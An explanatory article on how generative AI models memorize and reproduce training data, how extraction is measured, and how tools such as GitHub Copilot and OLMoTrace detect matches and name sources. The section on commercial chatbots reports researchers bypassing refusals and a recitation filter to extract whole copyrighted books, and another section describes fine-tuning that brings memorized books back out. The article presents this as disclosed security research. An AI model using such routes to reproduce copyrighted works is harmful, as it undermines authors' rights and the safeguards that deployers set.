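# Disclosing the source when AI output reproduces training data

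## What does it mean for an AI output to reproduce training data?

Generative AI models learn to produce text, code, images and music by training on very large collections of existing works. Most outputs don't closely match any single work, but sometimes an output repeats a passage, a function or a photograph from the training data almost exactly. The copy usually comes without the author's name or the license terms of the original. This raises the question of what the company behind the model owes to the person who receives the copy and to the author of the original.

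A programmer asks a code assistant for a function that reads dates in several formats. The assistant returns twenty lines that match a function in an open-source project, down to the variable names and one odd comment. The project uses the GNU General Public License (GPL), a copyleft licence that lets anyone use and change the code but requires anyone who distributes a work derived from it to do so under the same licence. The original file begins with the authors' names, a copyright notice and a reference to the GPL. The assistant's output includes none of these and gives no sign that they are missing.

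### How a model produces text

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights start out random. During training, software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for each possible next token from the tokens before it. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of such steps, the developer (the organisation that trains the model) can run the model using only the weights, without the training text.

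To answer a prompt, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around it picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this randomness, the same prompt can produce different answers.

It is also why a long exact copy is strong evidence that the model has memorised the text. Suppose the GPL function is 200 tokens long. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 90 per cent, the chance of getting all 200 in a row is 0.9 to the power of 200, or less than one in a billion. At 99 per cent per token, the chance is about 13 per cent. A model will produce the whole function with any regularity only if its weights very strongly favour that exact sequence at almost every step.

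### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

A model has memorized a piece of training data if it is possible, by any means, to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece, even if nobody has tried. Extraction is when someone deliberately causes the model to output memorized data. Regurgitation is when a model outputs memorized data, whether or not the user sought it. If the twenty lines came from the model's weights, the programmer who wanted a date function has encountered regurgitation. A researcher who enters the first five lines of the GPL function to see whether the model outputs the other fifteen is attempting extraction.

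"Near-exact" and "substantial" have no fixed thresholds. Researchers often count only word-for-word matches of about fifty tokens, because checking for those takes little computation. Under that rule, a copy that any programmer would recognise can go uncounted because a single variable was renamed.

Successfully extracting training data from a model is evidence that the model has memorized it, a point that *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) calls uncontroversial in machine learning. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who helped lead the early experiments on this, gives an example in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025). Given only the name "Ann Graham Lotz", the image generator Stable Diffusion returns a recognisable copy of a photograph of her from its training set. There are endless possible pictures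 of a person, so chance can't explain the match. Carlini is just as firm that models emit training data only some of the time.

The inference does not run the other way. A model may have memorized the GPL function and never output it, because no user happens on the right prompt or because an output filter, software that checks what the model produces, blocks it first. (Whether weights that hold the function are themselves a copy in the legal sense is a separate dispute.)

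Most of what a model learns in training is not memorization in this sense. A model writes `range` after `for i in` because a great many Python programs do, and no single program is the source. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure generalization, the information a model holds about the process that produces such data, separately from "unintended memorization", the information it holds about one specific dataset. They trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that models can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. As the amount of training data grew, models first filled that capacity, then unintended memorization fell as they began to generalize.

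OLMo 2 32B is a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that publishes its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) puts that data at 4.6 trillion tokens for the model's instruction-following version. If 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for a model of 32 billion parameters, far larger than any that Morris and colleagues trained, the weights have room for about a fortieth of a bit per training token. That is too little to store the whole training set. But this figure is an average, and the capacity need not be spread evenly across texts. A model is much more likely to memorize text that appears many times in its training data, as popular open-source code does.

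### Memory, retrieval and coincidence

Suppose the programmer notices the match. It has at least three possible explanations. The model may have memorized the function. The assistant may have searched the web while answering, found the project's page and copied from it. Or the match may be a coincidence, if anyone writing this function would write much the same thing.

If twenty lines of a model's code match its training data, down to an odd comment, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but a match of three lines that open a file easily could be. The boundary is harder to find than these examples suggest, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) show in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model, collected the fifty-token sequences that it could finish word for word from the first half, deleted those sequences from the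 training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still finish up to 40 per cent of them. For every one of these that they looked up, they found near-duplicates that had survived the deletion. They then removed any passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target. After that, about 1 per cent of the sequences could still be completed, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

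So a match with a particular file does not prove that the model memorized that file. For the GPL function, the more likely problem is near-duplicates. Programmers copy useful functions between projects, and some drop the notice. The model may have memorized the function from a dozen copies, only some of which still named the authors. In that case, "the source" could mean the original or the copy that most influenced the weights.

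Identifying the source is much simpler with retrieval. A system with web search sends a query and gives the model the text of the pages it receives, along with the user's question. The software has each page's address before the model starts its answer. In Anthropic's *Web search tool*, which lets its Claude models search while they answer, each search result comes with an address and a title, and the citations in the answer point back to the results. If the assistant had found the GPL project this way, it could easily have linked to it.

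Training turns each passage into small changes across a great many of a model's weights, which later passages change again, and it keeps no record of which passage caused which change. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) lists hard-to-trace provenance among the known weaknesses of models that rely on weights alone, because their knowledge is implicit. A programmer can ask an AI assistant where a function it produced came from, but the assistant generates that answer like any other output, one probable token at a time, so the project it names may be the right one, the wrong one or one that does not exist. Training also links a function only weakly to a notice at the top of its file, hundreds of lines above.

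A developer could try to train a model to make that connection. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) attached a unique identifier to each training document, trained a model to associate the identifier with the content, and then trained it further to cite the identifier when asked. The method worked on synthetic data. *Cite Pretrain* (2025), which has the same goal, describes the task as strictly harder than looking documents up, because the model has to learn the content and its identifier together and then use both correctly.

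A model may have access to the same text through both memory and retrieval. A popular GPL project, for example, is probably in the training data and is also a likely search result. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that in such cases the output alone cannot show whether the model drew on the retrieved page or on its weights. *Cited but Unused* (2026) distinguishes a correct citation, where the cited page supports the answer, from a faithful one, where the answer actually came from that page. A correct link is probably enough for a programmer, since it leads to the right project and licence, but someone trying to find out how much the model has memorized needs a faithful citation.

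### What a company can disclose

Debates about "transparency" tend to run together several kinds of disclosure that answer different questions.

A match notice is a message that a particular output matches an existing work, with the source and licence where known. The best-known example comes from GitHub, the code-hosting company that sells the coding assistant Copilot. GitHub (2023) announced a feature that lists the public repositories in which a suggestion appears, with their licences. According to GitHub's current documentation, when a programmer accepts a matching inline suggestion, a log records the addresses of the matching files and the name of any licence found. The programmer can then add attribution or remove the code. With such a notice, our programmer would learn about the GPL within seconds.

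Even so, the notice shows that a suggestion matches public code, but not why, because GitHub's software compares suggestions with an index of that code and does not inspect the model. Similarly, OLMoTrace searches a model's entire training data for word-for-word matches with its answers, but Liu and colleagues, who built it, warn that users should not treat the documents it finds as the cause of the output.

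A published memorization rate describes a whole model, averaged over a set of test prompts, and it depends heavily on which prompts are chosen. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three models whose training data is public. To try to extract training text, they prompted the models with the first fifty tokens of training documents, and between 0.14 and 0.52 per cent of the outputs were word-for-word training text at least fifty tokens long. With ordinary sentences as prompts, the share was at most 0.03 per cent. With no prompt or a single common word, the models reproduced about as much as they did with the document openings, or more, in three of the four pairings of model and training data. Most of that text was duplicated licences, code and templates. A company could honestly report any of these figures as its model's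 memorization rate, but none would help the programmer decide whether to keep the twenty lines.

A training data summary is a published description of the data used to train a model. Liu and colleagues' summary for OLMo 2 lists the datasets for each stage of training and gives a total of 3.2 billion documents. A summary like this might let the GPL project's authors work out that their code was probably in the training data. It contains no information about individual outputs, and a model can be trained on a project's code without memorizing any of it.

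Labeling content as AI-generated is a separate issue from disclosing its source. The label shows only that a machine produced the content, which a programmer who asked an AI for code already knows. An AI-generated poem unlike any existing text would carry the same label as one reproduced from training data.

### Who wants to know what

The author, here the group behind the GPL project, wants to know that the copying happened, and then to have the credit and licence terms that the GPL was supposed to secure. But the author is in the worst position of everyone involved to find out. Copilot's notice goes to the programmer's editor or chat window, not to the author, who would learn of the copy only by coming across it in somebody's published product.

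The user wants to know before shipping the code, mainly because of the licence. ITPro's *GitHub debuts Copilot tool making it easier to give credit to developers* quotes GitHub's other reasons for its feature: some programmers want to learn from the original, some would rather depend on the existing project than paste in new code, and some want to give or receive credit. A user can also prefer not to know, since a notice about the GPL may mean rewriting a function that already works.

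One or two companies stand between the author and the user. The developer trains the model, and the deployer offers the product, in this case the code assistant. Sometimes one company does both. The deployer wants to know how often the product will show other people's code to paying customers, and what happens if one of those customers is sued. If the deployer did not train the model, it may never have seen the training data. It can then compare outputs with public code, as GitHub does, but it cannot search the training collection itself, as the developer can. The developer also has the most to lose from publishing what it finds, because training collections are often proprietary and an author's lawyer can use a documented match.

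## How much training data do models reproduce, and how is it measured?

A developer knows what it trained its model on, so it can enter the first half of a training passage and check whether the model outputs the second half. Most published figures for memorization come from some version of this test. The versions differ so much that the same model can score below 1 per cent or above 90 per cent.

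### The fifty-token test

The usual test takes 100 tokens of training text. The tester enters the first 50 as a prompt and compares the next 50 the model generates with the original. The passage counts as extracted only if all 50 match. For the GPL function, which has 200 tokens over twenty lines, this would mean entering about the first five lines and checking whether the model produces the next five. The tester repeats this with many passages, typically a random sample of the training data, and reports the share extracted as the model's extraction rate.

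The test normally uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so a given prompt has only one possible output. Researchers call the test discoverable extraction.

Fifty tokens is roughly 37 words of English. The test needs a minimum length because short matches are very weak evidence of memorization. Any good model will follow "once upon a" with "time", whether or not it has memorized a particular fairy tale. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, explains that each extra word multiplies the ways a sentence could continue, so the chance of a coincidental match falls steeply with length. Coincidence can reasonably explain a five-word match, but generally not one of about 37 words. The exact minimum is a convention, and researchers deliberately set it high because they consider a false claim of memorization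 worse than a missed case.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al.) includes two checks on whether a 50-token match could be a coincidence. In one, the researchers ran the test on Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, using books published in 2025, after its training. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed. One of the novels supplied about 62,000 overlapping passages, and each had less than a one in a quadrillion chance of being reproduced.

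The other check tested Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on a book by the essayist Ta-Nehisi Coates. Phi 4 completed only famous quotations that appear in the book, including lines from the King James Bible and from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. A 50-token match is therefore very good evidence that the model memorized those words, though it may have memorized them from another copy, as with the GPL function.

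### More than one try

The standard test can miss memorized text because it makes only one attempt, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Commercial systems usually pick tokens with some randomness, and a user who doesn't get the passage can ask again. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) prompted Pythia 12B with the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data. The model's most probable choice was correct for the next 36 tokens, but for the 37th, the correct token ranked second. Greedy decoding chose the top-ranked token instead, the text diverged from the original, and the test recorded a failure. With random sampling, the model produced the whole passage 16.2 per cent of the time.

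Hayes and colleagues therefore replace the yes or no with a probability. Let *q* be the chance that one try yields the passage. One try then fails with probability 1 − *q*, and if the tries are independent, *n* of them all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of getting the passage at least once is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose *q*, the chance that a single try produces the passage, is 0.001. The chance that 693 tries all fail is 0.999 to the power of 693, which is almost exactly one half, so 693 tries give a 50 per cent chance of seeing the passage. A thousand tries produce it once on average, but give only a 63 per cent chance of seeing it, because some batches of a thousand will contain it twice or more and others not at all. Someone who wants to be 95 per cent sure of seeing it needs about 3,000 tries.

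Software can calculate *q* without sampling thousands of times by running the true passage through the model once and multiplying together the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens. Hayes and colleagues compared this calculation with actual sampling, using a thousand tries for each of 250 passages, and the results agreed. The calculation takes no more computation than the greedy test, but it requires the model's internal probabilities, which are available to the developer and to anyone who runs an open-weight model. Customers of commercial chatbots usually don't have them, so outsiders can rarely make this measurement, even though it is the most informative one.

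Hayes and colleagues decline to say what value of *q* is too high, because a company might accept a risk for a stock phrase that it would never accept for someone's personal details. The number of users also matters. If ten thousand people send a prompt for which *q* is 0.001, about ten of them will receive the passage.

### Whole books

A model can memorize an entire book even if it memorizes little of its training data on average. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* estimates that Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, may have memorized only about 0.6 per cent of the passages in Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used in training. Yet the model had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*, missing only an editor's foreword and an appendix.

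The researchers found this by sliding a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculating *q* for the second half of every window. *The Great Gatsby* gives about 27,000 windows. They counted a passage as extracted if *q* was at least 0.001, which requires the model to give each correct token a probability of about 87 per cent on average. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted passage.

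They did this for 200 books and 14 models. Half of the books were a random sample from Books3. The researchers chose the rest, including popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. The table gives coverage for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was one of the authors suing Meta. Each successive column sets a stricter minimum for *q*.

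| Model | Book | *q* at least 1% | *q* at least 10% | *q* at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

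Most books resemble *Sandman Slim*. Even at the loosest threshold, *q* of 0.001, the two Llama models had coverage below 2 per cent for most of the 200 books, though coverage was above 10 per cent for many others. An author can learn almost nothing from a model's average about whether it has memorized a particular novel, and not much from the result for another novel.

High coverage shows only that someone who already has the book can extract it in pieces, by supplying the opening of each piece. So the researchers tried to extract the entire book at once. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of the first chapter of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output. It produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book, about 300 pages long. The procedure involved no randomness, so the result did not depend on a lucky run.

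### Commercial chatbots

The models in that study continue whatever text they receive. Companies train commercial chatbots to hold a conversation and refuse certain requests, and often add output filters. A chatbot given 50 tokens of a novel is likely to respond with a comment or a question about what the user wants, so the standard test mostly fails to extract the text even if it is in the weights.

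Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried another approach on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the beginning of a book, often just its first sentence, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to bypass their safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request, but in early trials a safeguard against reciting copyrighted text cut Gemini off after a number of continuations, and the researchers had to bypass that too.

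An exact comparison would fail on output of this length, because a copy of 70,000 words will contain small errors. Ahmed and colleagues therefore use near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall, the share of the book's words that the output reproduces in long, nearly exact passages and in the right order. The software finds runs of words that match exactly and joins neighbouring runs if no more than two words separate them. It then discards anything shorter than 20 words, joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words, and keeps only passages with at least 100 matching words. Words in the gaps and passages in the wrong order don't count, so the measure tends to underestimate how much was reproduced.

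For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Ahmed and colleagues report these results:

| Model | nv-recall | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests | Safeguards bypassed to get started? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 | Yes |

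Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the models. Each row is a single run, with settings that differ to suit each model. GPT-4.1's score is also low partly because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, after about 3,200 words of near-verbatim text. That refusal doesn't show how much more the weights contain. When the researchers started again from the openings of later chapters, they could extract other memorized text.

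*Harry Potter* is an extreme case too. Ahmed and colleagues tested thirteen books, most of which they chose because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily. Even so, most of the experiments gave an nv-recall of 10 per cent or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94 per cent of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984* and two in the public domain, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. None of the four models got past the first step with *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel, or with a July 2025 novel that the researchers included as a check because none of the models could have trained on it.

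A small percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. Grok 3's score for *A Game of Thrones* was 1.3 per cent, which is about 3,700 words.

The researchers told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about the results on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days before publishing. All but xAI acknowledged the message. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application by the end of November. The method still worked on some of the systems on December 9. The companies have since replaced all four models. The results show that chatbots with safeguards could reproduce whole books in 2025, but the rates may be higher or lower for current models.

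### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

In March 2026, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) made a broader claim about fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. OpenAI and Google offer this as a service. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three models (DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to expand plot summaries into full passages, using one author's books as examples. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 books outside the fine-tuning set and compared the output with the originals.

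Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never matched more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, according to the paper, the models reproduced up to 85–90 per cent of a book, with unbroken runs of more than 460 words. The fine-tuning examples can't have been the source, because a model fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced long stretches of a book by Coates. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's for extracting Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Synthetic stories had much less effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that the books were already in the weights, and that fine-tuning on real literature made them accessible again.

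Cooper accepts the long runs as genuine extraction, and co-wrote an earlier study that recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from a fine-tuned ChatGPT, but disputes the 85–90 per cent figure. Cooper went public in September 2026 because people involved in lawsuits, or considering them, wanted to cite the paper by Liu and colleagues as evidence. The machine-learning conference ICML also lists the paper, with that figure in the abstract.

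The figure comes from a measure called book memorization coverage. Liu and colleagues generated 100 outputs for every passage and looked for any run of at least five words that also appears in the book. They then calculated what share of the book's words the runs from all the outputs cover together. A book with 300 passages yields 30,000 outputs, which contain about a hundred times as much text as the book.

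Five words is far fewer than 37. Cooper gives the example of "two cups on the table", which a model might have memorized but could just as easily write by chance. If that phrase appears in one output out of 30,000 and occurs six times in the book, all six places count as covered. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reports coverage of 20 to 51 per cent, even though no output matched its passage for more than 20 words in a row.

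Cooper also argues that the prompts may leak the text. The summaries are about half as long as the passages, follow the same order and contain names and some exact phrases. Liu and colleagues deleted matches of five or more words that also appear in the prompt. But if a summary says that Frodo decided, with his companion Sam, to go down to the marsh, a capable model may well write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorized anything. If the book contains that sentence, it still counts as coverage.

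Running the whole procedure, including the summaries, on books published after the models were trained would show how much this matters. Cooper objects that the paper has no such negative control. One of its other experiments suggests that the effect could be large. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories, the model's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3 to 19.4 per cent, while the longest run in any output stayed at 18 words. Liu and colleagues treat that result as almost no extraction. Cooper points out that this is inconsistent with their main results, where the same figure would count as a fifth of the book.

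Cooper is not neutral, having co-written both of the book studies above, which use rival measures. The paper doesn't mention Cooper's note, but its appendix contains two checks that bear on the objections. In one, Liu and colleagues scored each book against outputs the models had written for unrelated books. Average coverage was 11 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for books by the author in the fine-tuning set and 49 per cent for books by other authors. This is a fairly good answer to the worry about stock phrases, which would turn up in any output. The check doesn't address leaking prompts, because a summary of an unrelated book contains none of the names or events of the book being scored.

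The other check looks for leakage directly. Liu and colleagues found practically no correlation between how closely the summary resembled the original and the length of the longest run that the model reproduced, over some 73,000 combinations of passage and model. This is less convincing as an answer to Cooper's objection that leaked names and events could produce a great many short runs, because a measure that takes only the longest match for each passage will largely miss them.

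So the paper gives strong evidence that fine-tuning can bring out long memorized passages, but no reliable figure for how much of a book comes out. The 85–90 per cent is a different kind of result from the 95.8 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ahmed and colleagues started with the opening of a book and got the rest in order. The method in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* needs the book to write the summaries, and returns fragments that only someone with the book could sort. Cooper estimates that the outputs from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, which works out at roughly $140 a book.

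### Repetition and size

Repetition is the clearest influence on memorization, and people quote, excerpt and copy popular books all over the internet. *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* were both in Books3, so being in that collection can't explain the difference between them. Liu and colleagues found a fairly strong correlation (0.70, where 1 is perfect) between a book's coverage and its number of ratings on the website Goodreads. Their coverage scores are open to the objections above, but it's hard to see why leaks from the summaries would raise scores more for popular books. Removing duplicates before training is one of several ways developers can reduce memorization.

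Larger models within a family also memorize more. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and the 8B version much less of it. The pattern is weaker across families. Llama 1 65B is almost as large as Llama 3.1 70B, yet its coverage of *Harry Potter* at the 50 per cent threshold was about a tenth as high, so something else in the training must have mattered a great deal. For *Sandman Slim*, the much smaller Pythia 12B scored slightly above Llama 3.1 70B at that threshold, but both scores were so low that the difference may not mean much.

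Liu and colleagues also report that their three models, each from a different company, tended to reproduce the same parts of the same books. They take this as a sign that the companies trained on similar sources, and 80 of the 81 books are in Books3 or in Library Genesis, another pirated collection. Part of the overlap may instead come from the summaries, since all three models worked from the same ones and would have received the same text if any had leaked into them.

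The standard test, greedy decoding, is less accurate in the cases where accuracy matters most: larger models and passages that appear more often in the training data. Hayes and colleagues found that it underestimates extraction, and that the gap between its results and theirs grows in both cases.

### Ordinary use

Most users don't enter half of a passage to get the other half, since they would need to have the text already. Models reproduce much less text in response to more typical prompts, as Barmina and colleagues found when they used ordinary sentences. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* offers another rough guide. There, the unmodified GPT-4o wrote passages from summaries in the style of a named author, as it might for a user of a writing tool. The longest match in any of the 81 books was 26 words, which is too short to establish memorization by the 37-word standard.

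But the boundary between extraction and ordinary use isn't fixed. Grok 3 continued *Harry Potter* on a plain request, and the researchers encountered no safeguards, so a reader could probably have got pages of it just by asking. Fine-tuning also shifts the boundary. Liu and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of the matching runs of more than 20 words from the fine-tuned GPT-4o came from a different part of the book than the one summarized. A company that fine-tunes a model to write in a certain novelist's style could therefore give its customers that novelist's sentences, or another's, without anyone having asked for them. The memorization rate the developer measured before release would no longer apply to the product.

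Measuring regurgitation directly would require a sample of real conversations and text to compare them with. The company that runs the service has the conversations, but outside researchers generally don't. GitHub's count of how often Copilot's suggestions match public code is closer to a direct measurement than any of the book experiments.

### What developers publish

Hayes and colleagues say developers routinely include extraction rates in the technical reports that introduce new models. They cite 2024 reports on Google's Gemini and Gemma and on Meta's Llama, along with some reports from 2023. These rates generally come from discoverable extraction. Hayes and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, warn that rates from greedy decoding could differ substantially from how much extraction users see.

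The rates are also hard to compare because the test has no standard version. Hayes and colleagues mention one research team that used prompts of 50 to 500 tokens and another that limited both the prompt and the continuation to 32 tokens. Longer prompts bring out more memorized text, and shorter continuations are easier to match, so two developers could report different rates for models that have memorized the same amount. An average rate can also be accurate without showing writers that a model has heavily memorized their books, as with *1984* and Llama 3.1 70B.

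It is less clear whether developers have continued the practice with newer models. In January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues called the 100-token test the most common method in the release reports of leading models. But the two reports they cite, on Gemini and Llama, date from 2024, so they don't show what developers published about later models.

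## Can a system detect a match and name its source?

To find out whether the programmer's twenty lines were copied from somebody else's work, software has to compare them with existing works. GitHub, Google, Amazon and the Allen Institute for AI all offer some form of this comparison. Such a system can supply a link for a long exact copy within seconds, but it can miss a copy with small changes, and even a correct match may lead to the wrong author.

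### The matching procedure

Comparing an output with billions of files one by one would take far too long, so the operator builds a sorted index of their contents in advance, which lets the system find a match without searching every file.

The software may then normalise the text by removing differences that don't matter. Winnowing, the algorithm behind the plagiarism detector MOSS, deletes comments and whitespace from code before comparing it. A copy of the GPL function with different indentation would therefore still match. The comparison would also ignore the odd comment, which a person would probably notice first.

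The search can look for long runs of identical text or compare fingerprints. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an algorithm called Winnowing makes these fingerprints. The software cuts the normalised code into overlapping pieces of five characters, so `return` becomes `retur` and `eturn`. It converts each piece into a number and keeps the smallest of every four neighbouring numbers as a fingerprint. Four neighbouring pieces span eight characters, so two files that share any stretch of eight characters will have at least one fingerprint in common. Files that share many fingerprints probably share code.

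The operator also has to choose how long a match must be before it counts, as researchers do when they test for memorization.

Once the software finds a match, it looks up the licence, if the index includes one. Gurioli and colleagues use The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models. Each file comes with its repository's name, commit dates, any licences a scanner detected, and identifiers from Software Heritage, an archive of public source code. These identifiers lead to the file's full history and so to its authors. With this information, the product can block the output or show it with a match notice.

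### GitHub Copilot

Copilot offers suggestions while the programmer types, so its check has to be fast. GitHub allows 10 to 20 milliseconds to search an index of billions of files, which covers the public repositories on its own site. When it released the feature generally, GitHub said programmers would receive a notice if a suggestion of 150 characters or more matched public code. But in its current documentation, GitHub describes the comparison as covering the suggestion and "the surrounding code of about 150 characters", so code already in the file seems to count too. A passage of 150 characters is six or seven short lines, roughly the length of the 50-token passages in memorization tests.

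An individual user or an organisation's administrator chooses what happens to a match. With the Block setting, Copilot discards the suggestion, and the programmer never learns that the function exists elsewhere. With the Allow setting, Copilot keeps the suggestion and provides a reference. (The choice also affects GitHub's indemnity.)

Where the reference appears depends on the product. In Copilot Chat, the answer comes with a note that similar code exists and a link to the details. For suggestions in the editor, the reference goes into a log. GitHub tells users of JetBrains editors to open the editor's general log file and search it for "[Public Code References]". Each entry gives the time, the programmer's file and line, and the address and licence of every match. One of GitHub's sample entries lists one file under GPL-3.0 and another marked NOASSERTION, which means the software found no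 licence. GitHub's first announcement described a notification in the editor, but with a log, a programmer who never opens it won't find out about the match.

The log also has gaps, because it covers only suggestions that the programmer accepts without altering them.

GitHub says that matches typically occur in less than 1 per cent of suggestions. At a rate of half a per cent, a programmer who receives 200 suggestions a day would still get one match a day on average. The figure also leaves out any copies that the search missed. According to GitHub, matches almost never occur in an existing application, where the surrounding code shapes the suggestion, and are far more common in an empty or nearly empty file.

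In February 2026, GitHub extended code referencing to Copilot's coding agent, which writes code on its own. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the agent still produces matching code when an organisation has chosen the Block setting, but highlights it in the session log with a link to the original. A company that chose Block to keep GPL code out of its product therefore also has to read the agent's logs.

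Other companies can also use GitHub's search outside Copilot through Azure AI Content Safety, a Microsoft service for checking the output of AI products.

### OLMoTrace

GitHub searches current public code, whether or not the model trained on it, while OLMoTrace searches the trillions of tokens the model trained on.

Liu and colleagues, who built OLMoTrace, indexed every position in the training data and sorted the positions alphabetically by the text that follows them. For example, to find the longest match for the part of an answer that begins "the function returns", the software looks up where that text would belong in the sorted list. The text at one of the two neighbouring positions always begins with the longest match. The lookup takes about 40 steps, each of which halves the part of the list still to search. The software repeats this for every token in the answer.

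Most of the matches OLMoTrace finds are short and ordinary. To find the distinctive ones, it multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the lowest products, about one for every twenty tokens of the answer. It retrieves up to ten documents for each span and ranks them by how well their words match the whole conversation. The user sees the spans highlighted, with the documents beside them. The user can also find the original address of most web pages in the training data, but has to look for a licence there.

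In a test on 98 conversations, the search took 4.46 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens. That is more than 200 times as long as GitHub allows, but probably acceptable for a chat. The system needs a server with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of disk space, but no graphics processors.

Documents that match an output's wording are often about a different subject. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the documents, and it rated 63 per cent of the top-ranked ones relevant to the conversation. The rest contained the same words in a different context.

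OLMoTrace also works better on prose than on code, because a span cannot continue past a full stop or a line break. It could show the GPL function only as fragments, none longer than a line.

Any company that has its model's training data could run a system like this without publishing the whole collection, but users would see pieces of it. Liu and colleagues warn that this could make copyrighted or personal material in the data easier to find.

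### Google and Amazon

Google's Gemini API, which other companies use to build on its models, can return a citation with an answer. According to the API's reference page, *Generating content*, the citations cover passages "recited" from copyrighted material in the model's training data. A citation can include the start and end of the passage, a web address and, for code from GitHub, the licence, but each of these fields is optional. The API sends the citation to the deployer's software, so users see it only if the deployer chooses to display it.

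Gemini can also stop partway through an answer and return the code RECITATION, or IMAGE_RECITATION for a picture. The code alone doesn't identify the matched work. A safeguard of this kind cut off Gemini's continuations in the early trials of the book experiments.

Google's *How Gemini Code Assist works* says that the coding assistant will provide a citation when it "directly quotes at length" from a source, but doesn't say how long the quotation must be. It also describes a setting that blocks suggestions matching cited sources. When several pages contain the same content, Google's *Generative Code Assistance* says that Google will try to point to "a popular source". For the GPL function, that could be a well-known project that copied it. The same page leaves compliance with the licence to the user.

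There is some evidence that such links can be poor. Bifolco and colleagues studied Gemini and Bing Copilot and found that up to 48 per cent of the links Gemini provided with its code were unrelated to it, according to Gurioli and colleagues.

Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's older coding assistant, has references on by default in most editors, according to AWS's *Using code references*. In at least one of these editors, its log gives the licence, the source and the matching fragment. Amazon will stop supporting the Q Developer plugins on April 30, 2027, and AWS's *Amazon Q Developer IDE plugins end of support* directs users to Kiro, its newer coding assistant. Kiro has a similar log, but references are off by default, according to Kiro's *Code references*, updated in August 2026.

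Kiro's setting is labeled "Allow Kiro to generate code with references", which suggests that turning it off blocks matching code and does not just hide the source. In Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs, Q Developer can't show references, so it omits suggestions that would need them. If Kiro does the same, its default is closer to GitHub's Block setting than to copying code without disclosing the source.

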